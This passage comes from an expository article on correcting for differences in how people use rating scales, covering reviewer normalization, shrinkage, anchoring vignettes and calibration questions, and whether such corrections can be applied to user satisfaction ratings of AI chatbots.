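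probability = ½ · [1 + g / (1 + g)]

In the example, this gives a correct choice 17% of the time when the gap is 2 and 93% of the time when it is 6, or about 55% overall. They prove that the overall rate is above 50% for every pair of rising scales.

The improvement is small. If both reviewers were accurate, always choosing the higher score would never be wrong, but the new method would sometimes choose the lower one. The proof allows for any distortion in how reviewers report an item's value, but it assumes that the item has the same value for both of them.

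Wang and Shah also quote John Langford, a program chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012: "We experimented with reviewer normalization and generally found it significantly harmful." They suggest that a likely reason is that each reviewer scores only a few papers. An average of three or four scores is a poor measure of how strict a reviewer is, and subtracting it can remove more information than bias.

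### Shrinkage toward the average rater

Shrinkage is the usual remedy for having few ratings per person. It combines an estimate from the rater's own data with the average for all raters:

estimate = ω · (rater's own estimate) + (1 − ω) · (average of all raters)

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the real differences between raters, and V is the error variance of one rater's own estimate. V falls as the rater gives more ratings, so ω rises towards 1 and the rater's own data get more weight.

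In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained a reward model on the pooled preferences of PRISM participants. For each of 1,394 participants, Raj then fitted a straight line that predicts the person's ratings from the model's scores. The line's offset is how high the ratings are, and its slope is how steeply they rise with the reward score. Raj then applied shrinkage, which moves each person's offset and slope towards the average rater's.

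In PRISM, offsets had an estimated standard deviation of about 11 points on the 100-point scale, while individual ratings scattered around the common line by 23.5 points. These figures imply that a rater's own offset gets a weight of 51% after 5 ratings, 81% after 20 and 95% after 100. If someone's first five ratings average 20 points above the prediction, the method adds only about 10 points to the next prediction.

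| Method | Typical error in predicting a rating | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 points | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 points | −7.02% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 points | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement came from the offsets. Shrinking the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and shrinking the slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. The method did worse than a single line with about three ratings per person and better with five or more. Separate lines without shrinkage needed about 20 ratings per person to match the single line.

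The gain was smaller, at 5.88%, when Raj predicted ratings in conversations that the method had not used. Part of the original gain may therefore have come from similarities between ratings in the same conversation rather than from lasting habits. Even the best result leaves an error of more than 23 points, so most of the variation in people's ratings comes from something other than a personal offset or slope.

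Predictions became less accurate for 392 people (28.1%). Shrinkage treats people as more typical than their own ratings suggest, which works well on average but is a mistake for those who really are unusual. If everyone in a small group rates 10 points higher than average and has given only five ratings, the method will correct only about half of the difference, however many people join the group. Raj warns that people with few ratings may come disproportionately from underrepresented populations, and recommends checking separately how the method treats minorities.

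Demographic traits could not replace a person's own ratings. Raj tested age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. Only gender had a detectable relation with the offset, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. None had a detectable relation with the slope. Other researchers also found small group differences in PRISM, but the narrow sample limits both results.

A better prediction of someone's ratings is not necessarily a better measure of their satisfaction. Suppose that a person's satisfaction follows s = c + d·R, where R is the reward model's score. Their ratings will then follow

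r = (b + a·c) + (a·d)·R

The offset is b + a·c, so it combines the person's shift with how satisfied they are with a reply of a given score. Correcting the offsets reduced the error even when Raj shuffled the reward scores, so this part of the method needs no information about the replies. It needs only the person's usual rating level, which is also high for people who are always well served.

The slope a·d likewise combines stretch with how much a person values what the reward model scores highly. Raj concludes that the differences in slope in PRISM come mostly from differences in values, not from noise in the ratings. The evidence that noise is not the main cause is strong, because real differences between raters were about 16 times as large as the noise by Raj's measure. But lasting differences in stretch would also count as real differences between raters, so this ratio cannot show that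 values are the cause.

If Raj is right about values, a company that rescales everyone to the same slope will mistake differences in what people want for differences in how they use the rating scale. For example, someone who dislikes the long, cheerful replies that most users enjoy may use the whole scale, giving 90 to short replies and 10 to long ones. But if the reward score reflects the majority's taste, this person's ratings will hardly rise with it and may even fall. The fitted line will make them look like a rater who barely distinguishes good replies from bad.

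## Can vignettes and calibration questions reveal how each person uses the scale?

Normalization compares a person's ratings only with that person's other ratings, so it cannot distinguish a strict rater from a dissatisfied one. With anchoring vignettes, everyone also rates the same short description of someone else's situation. If one person rates it lower than another, the reason can't be a difference in the situation.

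### How anchoring vignettes work

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, introduced the method for surveys on politics and health. One of their questions was how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them, with five answers from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The method has four steps:

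1. People answer the question about themselves.
2. They answer the same question about several invented people, all of whom lack clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to address the problem and will probably win. Jane thinks it would be futile to vote for the opposition, because the government is certain to win. Moses cannot vote and suffers in silence.
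3. The researchers find where each person's own answer falls among that person's answers about the vignettes. With three vignettes there are seven positions, from 1 (below Moses) and 2 (level with Moses) up to 7 (above Alison).
4. They compare people's positions instead of their original answers.

Someone who claims "some say" but thinks Jane has "a lot of say" therefore ranks below someone who claims "little say" but thinks Jane has none.

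King and colleagues tried this with 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. In the original answers, the Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in an election that observers widely considered free and fair. The correction reversed the order, as 40% of the Chinese respondents had placed themselves below Moses. The researchers had no independent measure of political influence, so their evidence that the correction worked is that it agrees with what they knew about the two countries.

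The method assumes response consistency and vignette equivalence. Response consistency means that a person uses the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for their own case. It fails if, for example, people who feel inferior to the characters require more of themselves before they claim "a lot of say". Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands a vignette as showing the same level of the thing being rated, apart from random error. It fails if some readers think a vignette is about influence through elections and others think it is about personal connections.

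A person's position relative to the vignettes is imprecise when they give two vignettes the same answer or put them in an unusual order. King and colleagues therefore also developed a statistical model, later known as CHOPIT, which estimates how the thresholds between answers vary with traits such as age and country. With this model, researchers can show the vignettes to a random sample of people and use the results to correct everyone's answers.

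If people answer on a numerical scale and use it linearly, two vignettes are enough. Let v₁ and v₂ be the levels that the vignettes describe, z₁ and z₂ a person's ratings of them, and r the person's rating of their own case. Then

s = v₁ + (v₂ − v₁)·(r − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

where s is the person's felt satisfaction. The formula uses the two vignettes like the freezing and boiling points that fix a temperature scale.

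### One correction, two possible truths

In the earlier example, system X got a higher average rating than system Y (6.25 versus 6.125), although Y satisfied people more. Group A's ratings equalled its satisfaction, while group B's followed r = 2.5 + 0.5s, where r is the rating and s is satisfaction. Suppose both groups also rate two chatbot transcripts, one that merits a satisfaction of 3 and another that merits 7. Group A rates them 3 and 7, and group B rates them 4 and 6.

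B's ratings differ by 2 points where the transcripts differ by 4, so B's stretch is 2/4, or 0.5. The shift is 4 − 0.5·3, or 2.5. The formula converts B's rating of 4.5 for X into a satisfaction of 4, and B's 5.75 for Y into 6.5. Average satisfaction is now 6 with X and 6.5 with Y, so Y correctly comes out ahead.

But the same ratings could have another cause. Perhaps the transcripts are about a rash, and the weak answer gives general advice while the good one explains why the user should see a dermatologist this week. If B's members have no access to doctors, the weak answer may be worth 4 to them because it is more than they would otherwise have. The good one may be worth only 6 because they can't follow its advice. In that case, B's members use the scale the same way A's do, and their ratings of X and Y need no correction.

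| | B has a narrow scale | B finds the transcripts worth 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| B's ratings of the transcripts | 4 and 6 | 4 and 6 |
| B's ratings of X and Y | 4.5 and 5.75 | 4.5 and 5.75 |
| B's felt satisfaction with X and Y | 4 and 6.5 | 4.5 and 5.75 |
| Average satisfaction of A and B | X 6, Y 6.5 | X 6.25, Y 6.125 |
| Better system | Y | X |
| System that the correction picks | Y | Y |

In the second case, vignette equivalence has failed, so the correction replaces the better system with the worse one, and the mistake can't be detected from the ratings. A failure of response consistency would cause the same error. For example, B's members might agree that the transcripts are worth 3 and 7 and rate their own conversations candidly, but hold back when they rate a stranger's.

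A third transcript would partly test whether B has a narrow scale. If so, B should rate a transcript worth 5 at 2.5 + 0.5·5 = 5. A rating of 3.5 would mean that B's scale is not linear or that B sees at least one of the transcripts differently. But a rating of 5 would fit both columns of the table if B's view of the transcripts differs linearly from A's.

### Tests of the two assumptions

Angelini, Cavapozzi and colleagues (2014), in *Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?*, used vignettes to correct life satisfaction ratings from people aged 50 and over in ten European countries. Differences in scale use explained a large part of the gaps between countries, and correcting for them changed the countries' ranking. Whether the new ranking is better depends on the two assumptions, which other researchers have tested mainly with questions about health.

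Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, tested both assumptions with data on older people in England. If everyone understands the vignettes alike, the distance people perceive between any two of them should not vary with traits such as education, once the model allows for differences in scale use. It did vary, for both mobility and cognitive functioning. To test response consistency, the researchers compared the thresholds inferred from the vignettes with those inferred from objective measures of health. The two sets differed for both mobility and cognitive functioning, although a weaker version of the test did not reject response consistency for cognitive functioning.

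The largest of these tests, *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (2015), covers 52,388 people in ten countries. Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues found that response consistency mostly held, but vignette equivalence did not. People in different countries and social groups seemed to understand the same description as different levels of health. This is a serious result because vignettes are supposed to make group comparisons possible.

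Chatbot transcripts may work somewhat better than health vignettes. A sentence such as "Maria has trouble climbing stairs" leaves the reader to imagine the trouble. A transcript contains the full answer the reader has to rate, though the reader must still imagine needing it.

The economist Angus Deaton doubts that people who read the same vignette imagine the same situation. As Benjamin and colleagues report his objection, people may be unable to fully imagine a life unlike their own, and they will misjudge it in different ways. They may also differ in empathy or fill in details that the vignette leaves out. For example, Ana, who can see a doctor tomorrow, may read a transcript about a cough without grasping what it is like to have no doctor, while Ben knows what that is like. Ana and Ben would then be rating different situations.

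Filling in details does less harm than one might expect. At a 2026 workshop described in The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary* (2026), Daniel Benjamin argued that it does not invalidate the correction unless people ignore the vignette and simply rate their own lives. The Unjournal is an organization that publishes evaluations of research. The formula for two vignettes helps to explain the argument. Suppose that a person with satisfaction s imagines a vignette worth v as something between v and their own situation:

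imagined level = (1 − k)·v + k·s

where k is 0 for a perfect reader and 1 for someone who rates only themselves. With shift b and stretch a as before, the two differences in the formula become

r − z₁ = a·(1 − k)·(s − v₁)

z₂ − z₁ = a·(1 − k)·(v₂ − v₁)

Dividing the first by the second cancels a·(1 − k), so the formula still gives the right s, but it becomes more sensitive to noise. At k = 0.8, the person's ratings of the two vignettes are only a fifth as far apart as they would be at k = 0, so an accidental error in a rating has five times the effect.

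This argument covers only one kind of error. It does not help if the good transcript reminds people of their own situation but the weak one does not, or if the groups disagree about what makes an answer good, as in the rash example.

Deaton also proposed testing response consistency by checking whether people rate themselves the same as they rate a vignette character in exactly their own situation. This test is unusually practical for chatbots, because a company could, with permission, show users one of their own old conversations as if it were a stranger's.

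### Circles, lines and regions

Benjamin and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by adding questions that need no empathy. Nine of the 18 calibration questions were visual: how dark a circle is, how curvy some lines are, and how large a region of an imaginary continent is. The other nine were vignettes on fairly narrow subjects (memory, access to information, and freedom from crime in the neighbourhood). The questions came in groups of three, with a low, a middle and a high level, and people answered with the same 0–100 slider they used for their own well-being.

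If scale use is partly a general habit, people who give high ratings to circles in the visual questions should also give high ratings to their lives. The link was weak, with a correlation of 0.12 between a person's average on the visual questions and their average over 33 well-being questions. For the vignettes, the correlation was 0.39. Vignettes may capture more of the scale use that affects well-being ratings, or people may project their own lives into them, which would inflate the correlation. Benjamin and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

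In a follow-up survey, 701 people answered 388 calibration questions on 60 subjects. The researchers estimated that scale use on the other subjects predicts about three-fifths of the variance in scale use on any one subject. When they excluded visual questions and vignettes on matters such as government corruption, the share for the remaining vignettes was about three-quarters. A correction based on general scale use therefore leaves a substantial part of the differences uncorrected.

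The effect on conclusions depended on the subject. The table gives some results of a regression, which estimates how each trait is related to well-being when the other traits are equal. The numbers are points on the 0–100 scale.

| Trait | Life satisfaction: original | Corrected | Freedom from anxiety: original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 9.7 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| College degree | 2.1 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
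| Religious attendance (per step from 0 to 5) | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Income (per unit of its logarithm) | 5.1 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The correction halves the relation between religious attendance and freedom from anxiety but hardly changes most of the results for life satisfaction. This is because many demographic groups gave similar ratings to calibration questions with an average near 70 but different ratings to those with an average near 55. Average life satisfaction was 66, and average freedom from anxiety was 54. The same two groups may therefore need hardly any correction when they rate a good chatbot but considerable correction when they rate a mediocre one.

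Differences between groups were small compared with those between individuals. Demographic traits explained 7% of the variance in shift and 14% of the variance in stretch. Married people's shift was about 1.2 points higher than that of otherwise similar people, while the standard deviation across individuals was 7.9 points.

To test the whole approach, the researchers asked people to rate their height from 0 to 100 and also to report it in feet and inches. A perfect scale would give a standardized regression coefficient of 1. The correction raised the coefficient from 0.49 to 0.85 for height, and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight. Part of the rise comes from dividing the corrected ratings by a standard deviation from which the researchers had removed random errors. A smaller standard deviation produces a larger coefficient even if nobody's scale use has changed.

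The same caution applies to inequality in well-being. The correction reduced the variance of all four main well-being measures by more than half, but about four-fifths of the reduction came from removing random errors and only one-fifth from correcting for differences in scale use.

The sample is another weakness. Of 5,466 online workers with complete demographic answers, 39% failed the quality checks. Removing them lowered the share who said they were married from 66% to 50%. A company that screened its users this strictly could remove much of a group along with the careless answers.

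### Evaluations and a revised study

In The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), two well-being researchers, Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati, evaluated the study and each gave it 95 out of 100. Kaiser's main theoretical concern is a trade-off between the two assumptions. People probably all see a given circle as equally dark, but they may not use the scale for circles the way they use it for their own lives. They are more likely to use the scale the same way for a vignette about life satisfaction, but less likely to all understand the vignette the same way. It is unclear whether any single question can satisfy both assumptions.

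Kaiser also asked for a comparison with older vignette models and for evidence from other countries and better samples. Prati's main worry was that even two extra questions are a burden in a large survey. The study also didn't make clear how well the correction works with two or three questions instead of 18. Prati suspects that this is one reason why few large surveys have adopted vignettes in the past 20 years.

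Kaiser considered the small change in the life satisfaction results the most important finding, and good news for the field, but added that further work might overturn it. New data from the same team now cast doubt on that finding. At the workshop in March 2026, Benjamin presented results from about 10,000 people in a nationally representative American internet panel. They answered three visual questions and three vignettes about life satisfaction, which the 18 earlier questions had left out.

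| Trait | Life satisfaction: original | Corrected with life satisfaction vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Income (per unit of its logarithm) | 3.65 | 5.93 |
| Unemployed | −5.83 | −7.21 |
| Married | 5.21 | 5.47 |

The correction increased the relation with income by more than 60%, because richer people gave lower ratings to the same vignettes. They may use lower numbers for everything. They may also find the life in the vignette worse than a poorer person would, because it would be a step down for them. In that case, the correction exaggerates the effect of income. If richer people had only filled the gaps in the story with their own comforts, they would have rated it higher.

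The difference from the earlier results could be due to the better sample or the new vignettes. In the new data, the correction also raised the correlation between subjective and objective height, from 0.49 to 0.60, but this was a smaller increase than before. For weight, the correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.51.

Two of the researchers, Miles Kimball and Ori Heffetz, said at the workshop that the correction can change the estimated monetary cost of unemployment by a factor of five. Economists estimate this cost by dividing the unemployment coefficient by the income coefficient. In the table, the correction lowers that ratio only from 1.60 to 1.22. The fivefold change may come from another version of the correction, in which case the choice of version matters as much as the decision to correct.

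### A calibration design for AI feedback

The following design is a proposal. It adapts the methods above to a company that collects satisfaction ratings from users in several countries.

Each participant would first rate their own latest conversation, as King and colleagues recommend, and then answer six calibration questions in random order. Three would be visual and three would be short transcripts, with one of each type at a low, middle and high level. The question, scale and screen should be the same as for ordinary feedback. For the visual questions, curved lines are safer than grey circles because phone screens differ in brightness.

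The transcripts should cover tasks where anyone can see whether the answer worked, such as converting a recipe or repairing a spreadsheet formula. Health, politics and friendly conversation are unsuitable because people differ in what they need or enjoy. Each transcript should include what the user wanted, what other help they had, and the outcome, so that respondents have less to guess. Different random samples of respondents should receive different sets of transcripts, so that the result does not depend on any one transcript.

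For a thumbs-up button, participants would read several transcripts and say whether each deserves a thumbs-up. In the earlier example, group A's threshold was a satisfaction of 7 and group B's was 9, so A would approve of a transcript with a satisfaction of 8 and B would not. The company could learn each group's threshold this way, but it would have to estimate separately how often people press the button in ordinary use, because the task requires an answer every time.

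Kimball suggested asking about the same thing both objectively and subjectively, which can serve as a check on the correction. A chatbot company already has many objective measurements, so it could ask users to rate the length of a reply from 0 to 100 and compare their ratings with the word count. If the correction does not make the ratings track word counts more closely, the company has little reason to trust it for satisfaction ratings.

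Even with 18 questions, Benjamin and colleagues could measure one person's scale use only roughly. The typical error was 4.1 points for the shift, where real differences between people have a standard deviation of 7.9 points, and 0.27 for the stretch, where the standard deviation is 0.29. The table extends these figures to fewer questions, assuming that the questions are equally informative and their errors are independent.

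| Calibration questions per person | Error for one person: shift | Stretch | Error for the average of 1,000 people: shift | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4.1 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.013 |
| 6 | 7.1 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.023 |

With six questions, the error in estimating one person's stretch is larger than the real differences between people, so an individual correction would be mostly noise. But the average stretch of a thousand people is precise even with three questions each, so a company would do better to ask many users a few questions than to question a few users at length. It also needs to ask only a random sample of each group, because King and colleagues' method does not require everyone to rate the vignettes.

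Errors in estimating a person's stretch do not cancel out when a company corrects each rating and then averages the results. Suppose that someone's scale agrees with the average rater's at 60 and has a stretch of 0.5. A rating of 80 then means a satisfaction of 60 + 20/0.5, or 100. If the company estimates the stretch as 0.8, it gets 85, and if it estimates 0.2, it gets 160. Both estimates are off by 0.3, but the corrected ratings average 122.5 instead of 100. Benjamin and colleagues therefore advise against correcting single answers. Instead, they correct averages and other statistics of the whole sample.

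Their simplest method for comparing groups estimates what each person would report for something of average quality, and subtracts this from the person's actual rating. This removes differences in level but leaves B's answers compressed, so the method can fail if the groups' stretches differ as much as A's and B's. A's satisfaction with X is 8 and B's is 4, a gap of 4 points, while their ratings differ by 3.5. Average satisfaction with X is 6, which A would report as 6 and B as 5.5. Subtracting these values leaves a gap of 3 points, which is further from the true gap than the original 3.5. In the survey data this made little difference, but a company should check by also dividing each group's result by the group's average stretch.

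Group averages have a smaller bias of their own. If a group's members differ in stretch, then

average rating − average satisfaction = average shift + (average stretch − 1)·(average satisfaction) + covariance of stretch and satisfaction

The calibration questions give the first two terms. The covariance is negative if more satisfied members have smaller stretches. In Benjamin and colleagues' survey, the covariance lowered average life satisfaction by about one point out of 100, so it matters only when the averages being compared are close.

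People's shifts are less stable than their stretches, so a new random sample every month would keep the shift up to date, while the stretch would need measuring only once or twice a year. Most of the transcripts should stay the same each time. If users rate the same transcript 70 one year and 55 the next, their standards have risen, which may also explain a fall in ratings of the current system.

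In an A/B test, both groups need to answer calibration questions after using their version, because a much better version may change what users mean by a 7. Kaiser stressed at the workshop that researchers know nothing yet about whether interventions such as cash or therapy change how people use rating scales.

**Languages.** People should answer the calibration questions in the same language they use to rate the system, since Harzing found that a questionnaire's language can change the answers. Visual questions need only their labels translated. Transcripts are harder, because a translation can make the AI's answer clumsier or more polite. The company could randomly assign bilingual users to one of two language versions. If the two groups' ratings differ, either the translation has changed the transcript or the language has changed how people use the scale, and the visual questions can help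 the company tell which. King and colleagues also adapted the names in their vignettes to each respondent's culture and sex where they could.

There is little evidence on calibration questions in poorer countries. The Unjournal lists whether the methods work there as an open question, and Benjamin and colleagues ran all their surveys in the United States. A company should run a pilot in each country to check that people put the low, middle and high transcripts in the expected order. The check should use group averages, because even among Benjamin and colleagues' online workers, individuals' rankings within a set of three matched the intended order in only 68% of cases.

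Adding participants will not reveal whether groups A and B see the transcripts differently. The company should therefore compare its results without any correction, with a correction based only on the visual questions, and with one based only on the transcripts.

In the example, suppose A rates two sets of lines 3 and 7. If B rates them 4 and 6, B uses a narrow range for curves as well as for chatbots, and Y comes out ahead under both corrections. If B rates them 3 and 7, X comes out ahead under the visual correction and Y under the transcript correction. B's members may then have a rating habit that applies only to satisfaction, or they may actually value the transcripts differently. More ratings of the same kind won't show which explanation is right, so the company would have to ask B's members what they needed from the answers and whether they got it.

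## When does a correction erase a real difference in welfare?

A company learns more by asking group B's members what they needed and whether they got it than from any correction for scale use. Even if it knew exactly how each rater shifts and stretches the scale, it would learn only how satisfied people feel, and people can feel equally satisfied with good and bad service.

### Four reasons for the same gap

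Suppose that group A gives an assistant an average rating of 6 and group B gives it 8. There are at least four possible reasons:

- Higher numbers: B's members feel the same as A's but add two points to every rating.
- Lower expectations: both groups get the same help, but B's members expected less and are more pleased with it.
- Adaptation: the assistant makes more mistakes in B's language, but after years of poor services B's members have stopped minding mistakes.
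- Greater benefit: the assistant does more for B's members, who have nobody else to ask.

A perfect correction for scale use reverses the formula r = b + a·s and returns felt satisfaction, s = (r − b)/a. As a simplification, felt satisfaction can be split into three parts:

s = w + q + d

Here w is the benefit a person gets, q is what low expectations add to their satisfaction, and d is what adaptation adds. The correction removes b and a but leaves q and d, which are part of s. The table gives B's lead over A in each case, using invented values of w.

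| Reason for B's higher ratings | Ratings | Felt satisfaction, as a perfect correction returns it | Benefit | Ratings after subtracting each rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher numbers | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower expectations | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptation | +2 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Greater benefit | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |

The perfect correction matches the benefit in the first and last rows. In the adaptation row it is wrong by three points, and a developer using it to find badly served groups would miss B. Subtracting each rater's average comes closer in that row only because it always produces a gap of zero, which also erases B's advantage in the last row.

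Actual calibration questions can remove more than a perfect correction would. If low expectations also make B's members lenient when they rate a transcript of someone else's conversation, a correction based on transcripts will subtract q along with the shift, while one based on questions about circles and lines will leave q in place. A correction based on transcripts might also remove part of d, if people who have stopped minding mistakes in their own conversations overlook them in a stranger's too. Whether removing q and d is an improvement depends on what the company wants to measure.

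### What should the corrected number stand for?

A company could aim to measure felt satisfaction, informed preference or objective benefit. Ben, who has no doctor and gave a mediocre medical answer an 8, would get a different score on each measure.

If the target is felt satisfaction, the developer should correct Ben's 8 only for his generous use of the scale. His relief at getting more than he expected and his contentment after years without treatment are real feelings, so they should still count. This target suits a role-playing character or a joke generator, where the main purpose is enjoyment. It is a poor fit for medical advice, because Ben would be just as satisfied with a confident wrong answer. It is also open to Sen and Nussbaum's objection that people who have adapted to deprivation will seem to need nothing.

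An informed preference is what Ben would choose if he knew the relevant facts, such as how often answers like this one are wrong and what a better answer would have said. A developer could approximate it by asking for ratings a week later, when users know whether the formula worked or the rash went away, or by showing them a checked answer beside the original and asking again. This should reduce the effect of low expectations, at least among people who expected little because they had never seen anything better. It may not reduce adaptation, since someone can know that a better option exists and still not want it. Fewer users reply to delayed questions, and those who do are probably unrepresentative. If Ben picks the checked answer, his choice alone does not show whether getting it matters more to him than to Ana.

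If the target is objective benefit, the developer measures whether Ben's health improved and treats his satisfaction as one result among others. Adaptation can't hide a failure here, because an untreated illness is still an illness even if the person has adapted to it. But someone has to decide what counts as a benefit. A developer who regards long friendly chats as a waste of time will record them as a loss, even if a lonely user values them. Khader's warnings about outsiders who diagnose adaptation too readily also apply to companies, especially if their staff and the users live in different countries.

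A company can use different targets for different tasks. It could judge companionship by how satisfied users feel and tax advice by whether the return was correct, as long as it decides this before it sees which target favours its new model.

### Equal spread as an equal say

Dividing each rater's scores by their spread mismeasures felt satisfaction whenever some people really care more than others. The practice can still be defended as a rule of fairness. Economists call a similar rule relative utilitarianism, which assigns 0 to each person's worst alternative and 1 to their best, then selects the alternative with the highest total.

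If a person's best option has the value 1 and their worst has the value 0, their choices between gambles can determine the values in between without any ratings. Suppose that a company can release a medical assistant in a brief, a balanced or a detailed version. Groups A and B are equal in size, everyone in A has a doctor and no one in B does, and people's choices between gambles follow their felt satisfaction. A member of group A likes the brief version best and the detailed one least. If this person finds the balanced version exactly as good as an 80% chance of the brief one and a 20% chance of the detailed one, its value for them is 0.8.

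| Version | Felt satisfaction: A | B | Average | Value from 0 to 1: A | B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 8 | 2 | 5.0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Balanced | 7.8 | 4 | 5.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Detailed | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Relative utilitarianism and an average of z-scores would both select the balanced version. Compared with the detailed version, it makes A's members 0.8 points more satisfied and B's members 4 points less satisfied.

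Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived the rule from weakened versions of the conditions that the economist Kenneth Arrow had used to prove that no method of combining rankings is fully satisfactory. Karni and Weymark (2024) give a shorter argument in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*. They assume that individuals and society both choose rationally between gambles, and that society follows any preference that everyone shares. They add an impartiality condition, which says that society should be indifferent between two options if two people disagree about them, one would gain exactly as much as the other would lose, and everyone else is indifferent. If people's preferences vary enough, these assumptions imply that society must weigh everyone equally.

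The argument's moral force depends on measuring gains and losses on a scale from 0 to 1, which Karni and Weymark defend as an ethical choice. Using this scale treats people as having "the same capacities for achieving well-being even if they do not". They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that such a postulate rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

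Correcting for scale use is attractive as a principle for a company that can't tell strong feelings from wide use of the scale, because nobody gets more influence by being excitable or giving extreme answers. A person who is hard to please also counts as much as one who is easily delighted.

The objection to the rule is that some people have more at stake. In the example, B's satisfaction varies six times as much as A's, but the rule treats the two ranges as equal. Karni and Weymark would reply that differences in people's capacity for well-being should not matter. That reply is less convincing here, because A's and B's members may be equally capable of satisfaction. They differ in whether they have a doctor, and fairness does not seem to require a company to ignore that.

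Rescaling across a wider range of decisions is a partial answer. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* is mainly about how to weigh rival moral theories, but also applies its arguments to people. It distinguishes narrow normalization, which rescales within each decision, from broad normalization, which rescales across all the decisions someone might face. Suppose both groups' satisfaction ranges from 1 to 9 over everything they use an assistant for. On that broad scale, the choice between the three versions is worth up to 1/8 to a member of A and 6/8 to a member of B, and the detailed version wins. A developer who rescales reward scores separately for each prompt is using narrow normalization, which gives a prompt about the wording of a party invitation as much weight as one about the dose of a medicine.

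Broad normalization can reflect that a person cares more about some decisions than about others, but it can't reflect that one person has more at stake than other people in everything. Narrow methods have a further fault. The same paper proves that they can recommend option A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Both kinds of scaling depend on which alternatives they include. Suppose the company adds a rude fourth version, and satisfaction with it is 1 in group A and 2 in group B. A's range grows from 1 point to 7, so the differences between the original versions count for much less in group A. The detailed version then wins even with narrow scaling, although nobody has changed their mind about the first three. The abstract of Dhillon and Mertens's paper opens with a quotation that accepts this kind of dependence. Without a shared unit, the only way to judge how strongly someone prefers one option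 to another is to compare both with further options.

Equal say can also be interpreted in more than one way. Sen pointed out that fixing the worst and best options at 0 and 1 is only one of several equally symmetrical systems. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that giving everyone equal variance, as z-scores do, captures equal say better than giving everyone an equal range. *Fair Utilitarianism* remarks that economists have proposed the 0-to-1 scale many times and criticized it almost as often.

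A company that adopts the rule also gives up some ways of treating users differently. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, derive it from three conditions on the choices of a social planner, someone who decides for a whole society. One is that the trade-off between two people depends only on those two people's preferences, so the planner cannot give extra weight to someone whose preferences are unlike everyone else's, even to protect minorities. Another rules out giving people less weight because the planner thinks they have bad taste. Börgers and Choo use the conditions to describe what a planner's choices reveal, and do not recommend them. On that reading, a company's normalization formula reveals how it trades one user's interests against another's, even if its engineers chose the formula for convenience.

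### Do people act on their ratings?

Ratings alone can't distinguish between the four reasons for B's higher scores, but what people do afterwards can help. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used surveys that followed people for 34 years in Germany, 25 in the United Kingdom and 20 in Australia. They checked whether satisfaction with a home, partner, job or health in one year predicted moving house, separating, changing jobs or going to hospital in the next.

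A single satisfaction number predicted these events, and the relation was close to a straight line in most cases. In 9 of 12 comparisons, it also predicted them better than income, education, employment, family size and several other facts combined, though mostly by small margins. For moving house in Germany, the two models explained 9.1% and 8.9% of the variance. According to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*, people who rated their job satisfaction 6 out of 7 had only a 10% probability of quitting.

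Kaiser and Oswald's findings are strong evidence that the numbers contain information about feelings, but much weaker evidence that one person's 8 means the same as another's. Their main analysis compares each person with their own average over the years, so a lasting shift in someone's answers cancels out. The results would look the same if half of the respondents added two points to every answer.

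The same kind of data could test for group differences, however. Suppose that 10% of the A members who rate a chatbot 6 cancel their subscription within a month, compared with 4% of those who rate it 8. If 10% of the B members who rate it 8 also cancel, their 8 probably corresponds to A's 6. If only 4% cancel, B's members probably feel as satisfied as their ratings suggest. In Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*, Kaiser says that making this sort of comparison between men and women, or between ages, would be an interesting next step. He adds that nobody knows whether the original results hold in low- and middle-income countries.

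Staying with a service doesn't show satisfaction if people have no alternative. Ben may keep using a chatbot he dislikes because he has no doctor. A company could reduce this problem by offering a random sample of each group the same free alternative and counting who takes it. Even then, the test would only separate the first row of the earlier table from the other three. Users who have adapted to bad service stay because they are satisfied, as do users who get good service.

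### How comparable and how even are people's scales?

*Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, by Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues, describes a pilot in which the Happier Lives Institute, a well-being research organization, tried several tests of comparability side by side. The pilot had only 128 participants, all in the United Kingdom. That was too few to estimate how far groups differ, but some of their answers are relevant to adaptation.

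In a survey that asked what a 10 for life satisfaction meant, 34% of participants chose the most satisfied that any human could be, while 42% chose the most satisfied that they personally could become. A person with poor prospects who uses the second meaning can give a poor life a high rating. Some apparent adaptation may therefore be scale use, which a correction could in principle remove. The evidence for this is thin, because average life satisfaction hardly differed between people who chose the two meanings, and 30% of participants described the two ends of the scale inconsistently. Some of them may never have thought about the ends before taking the survey.

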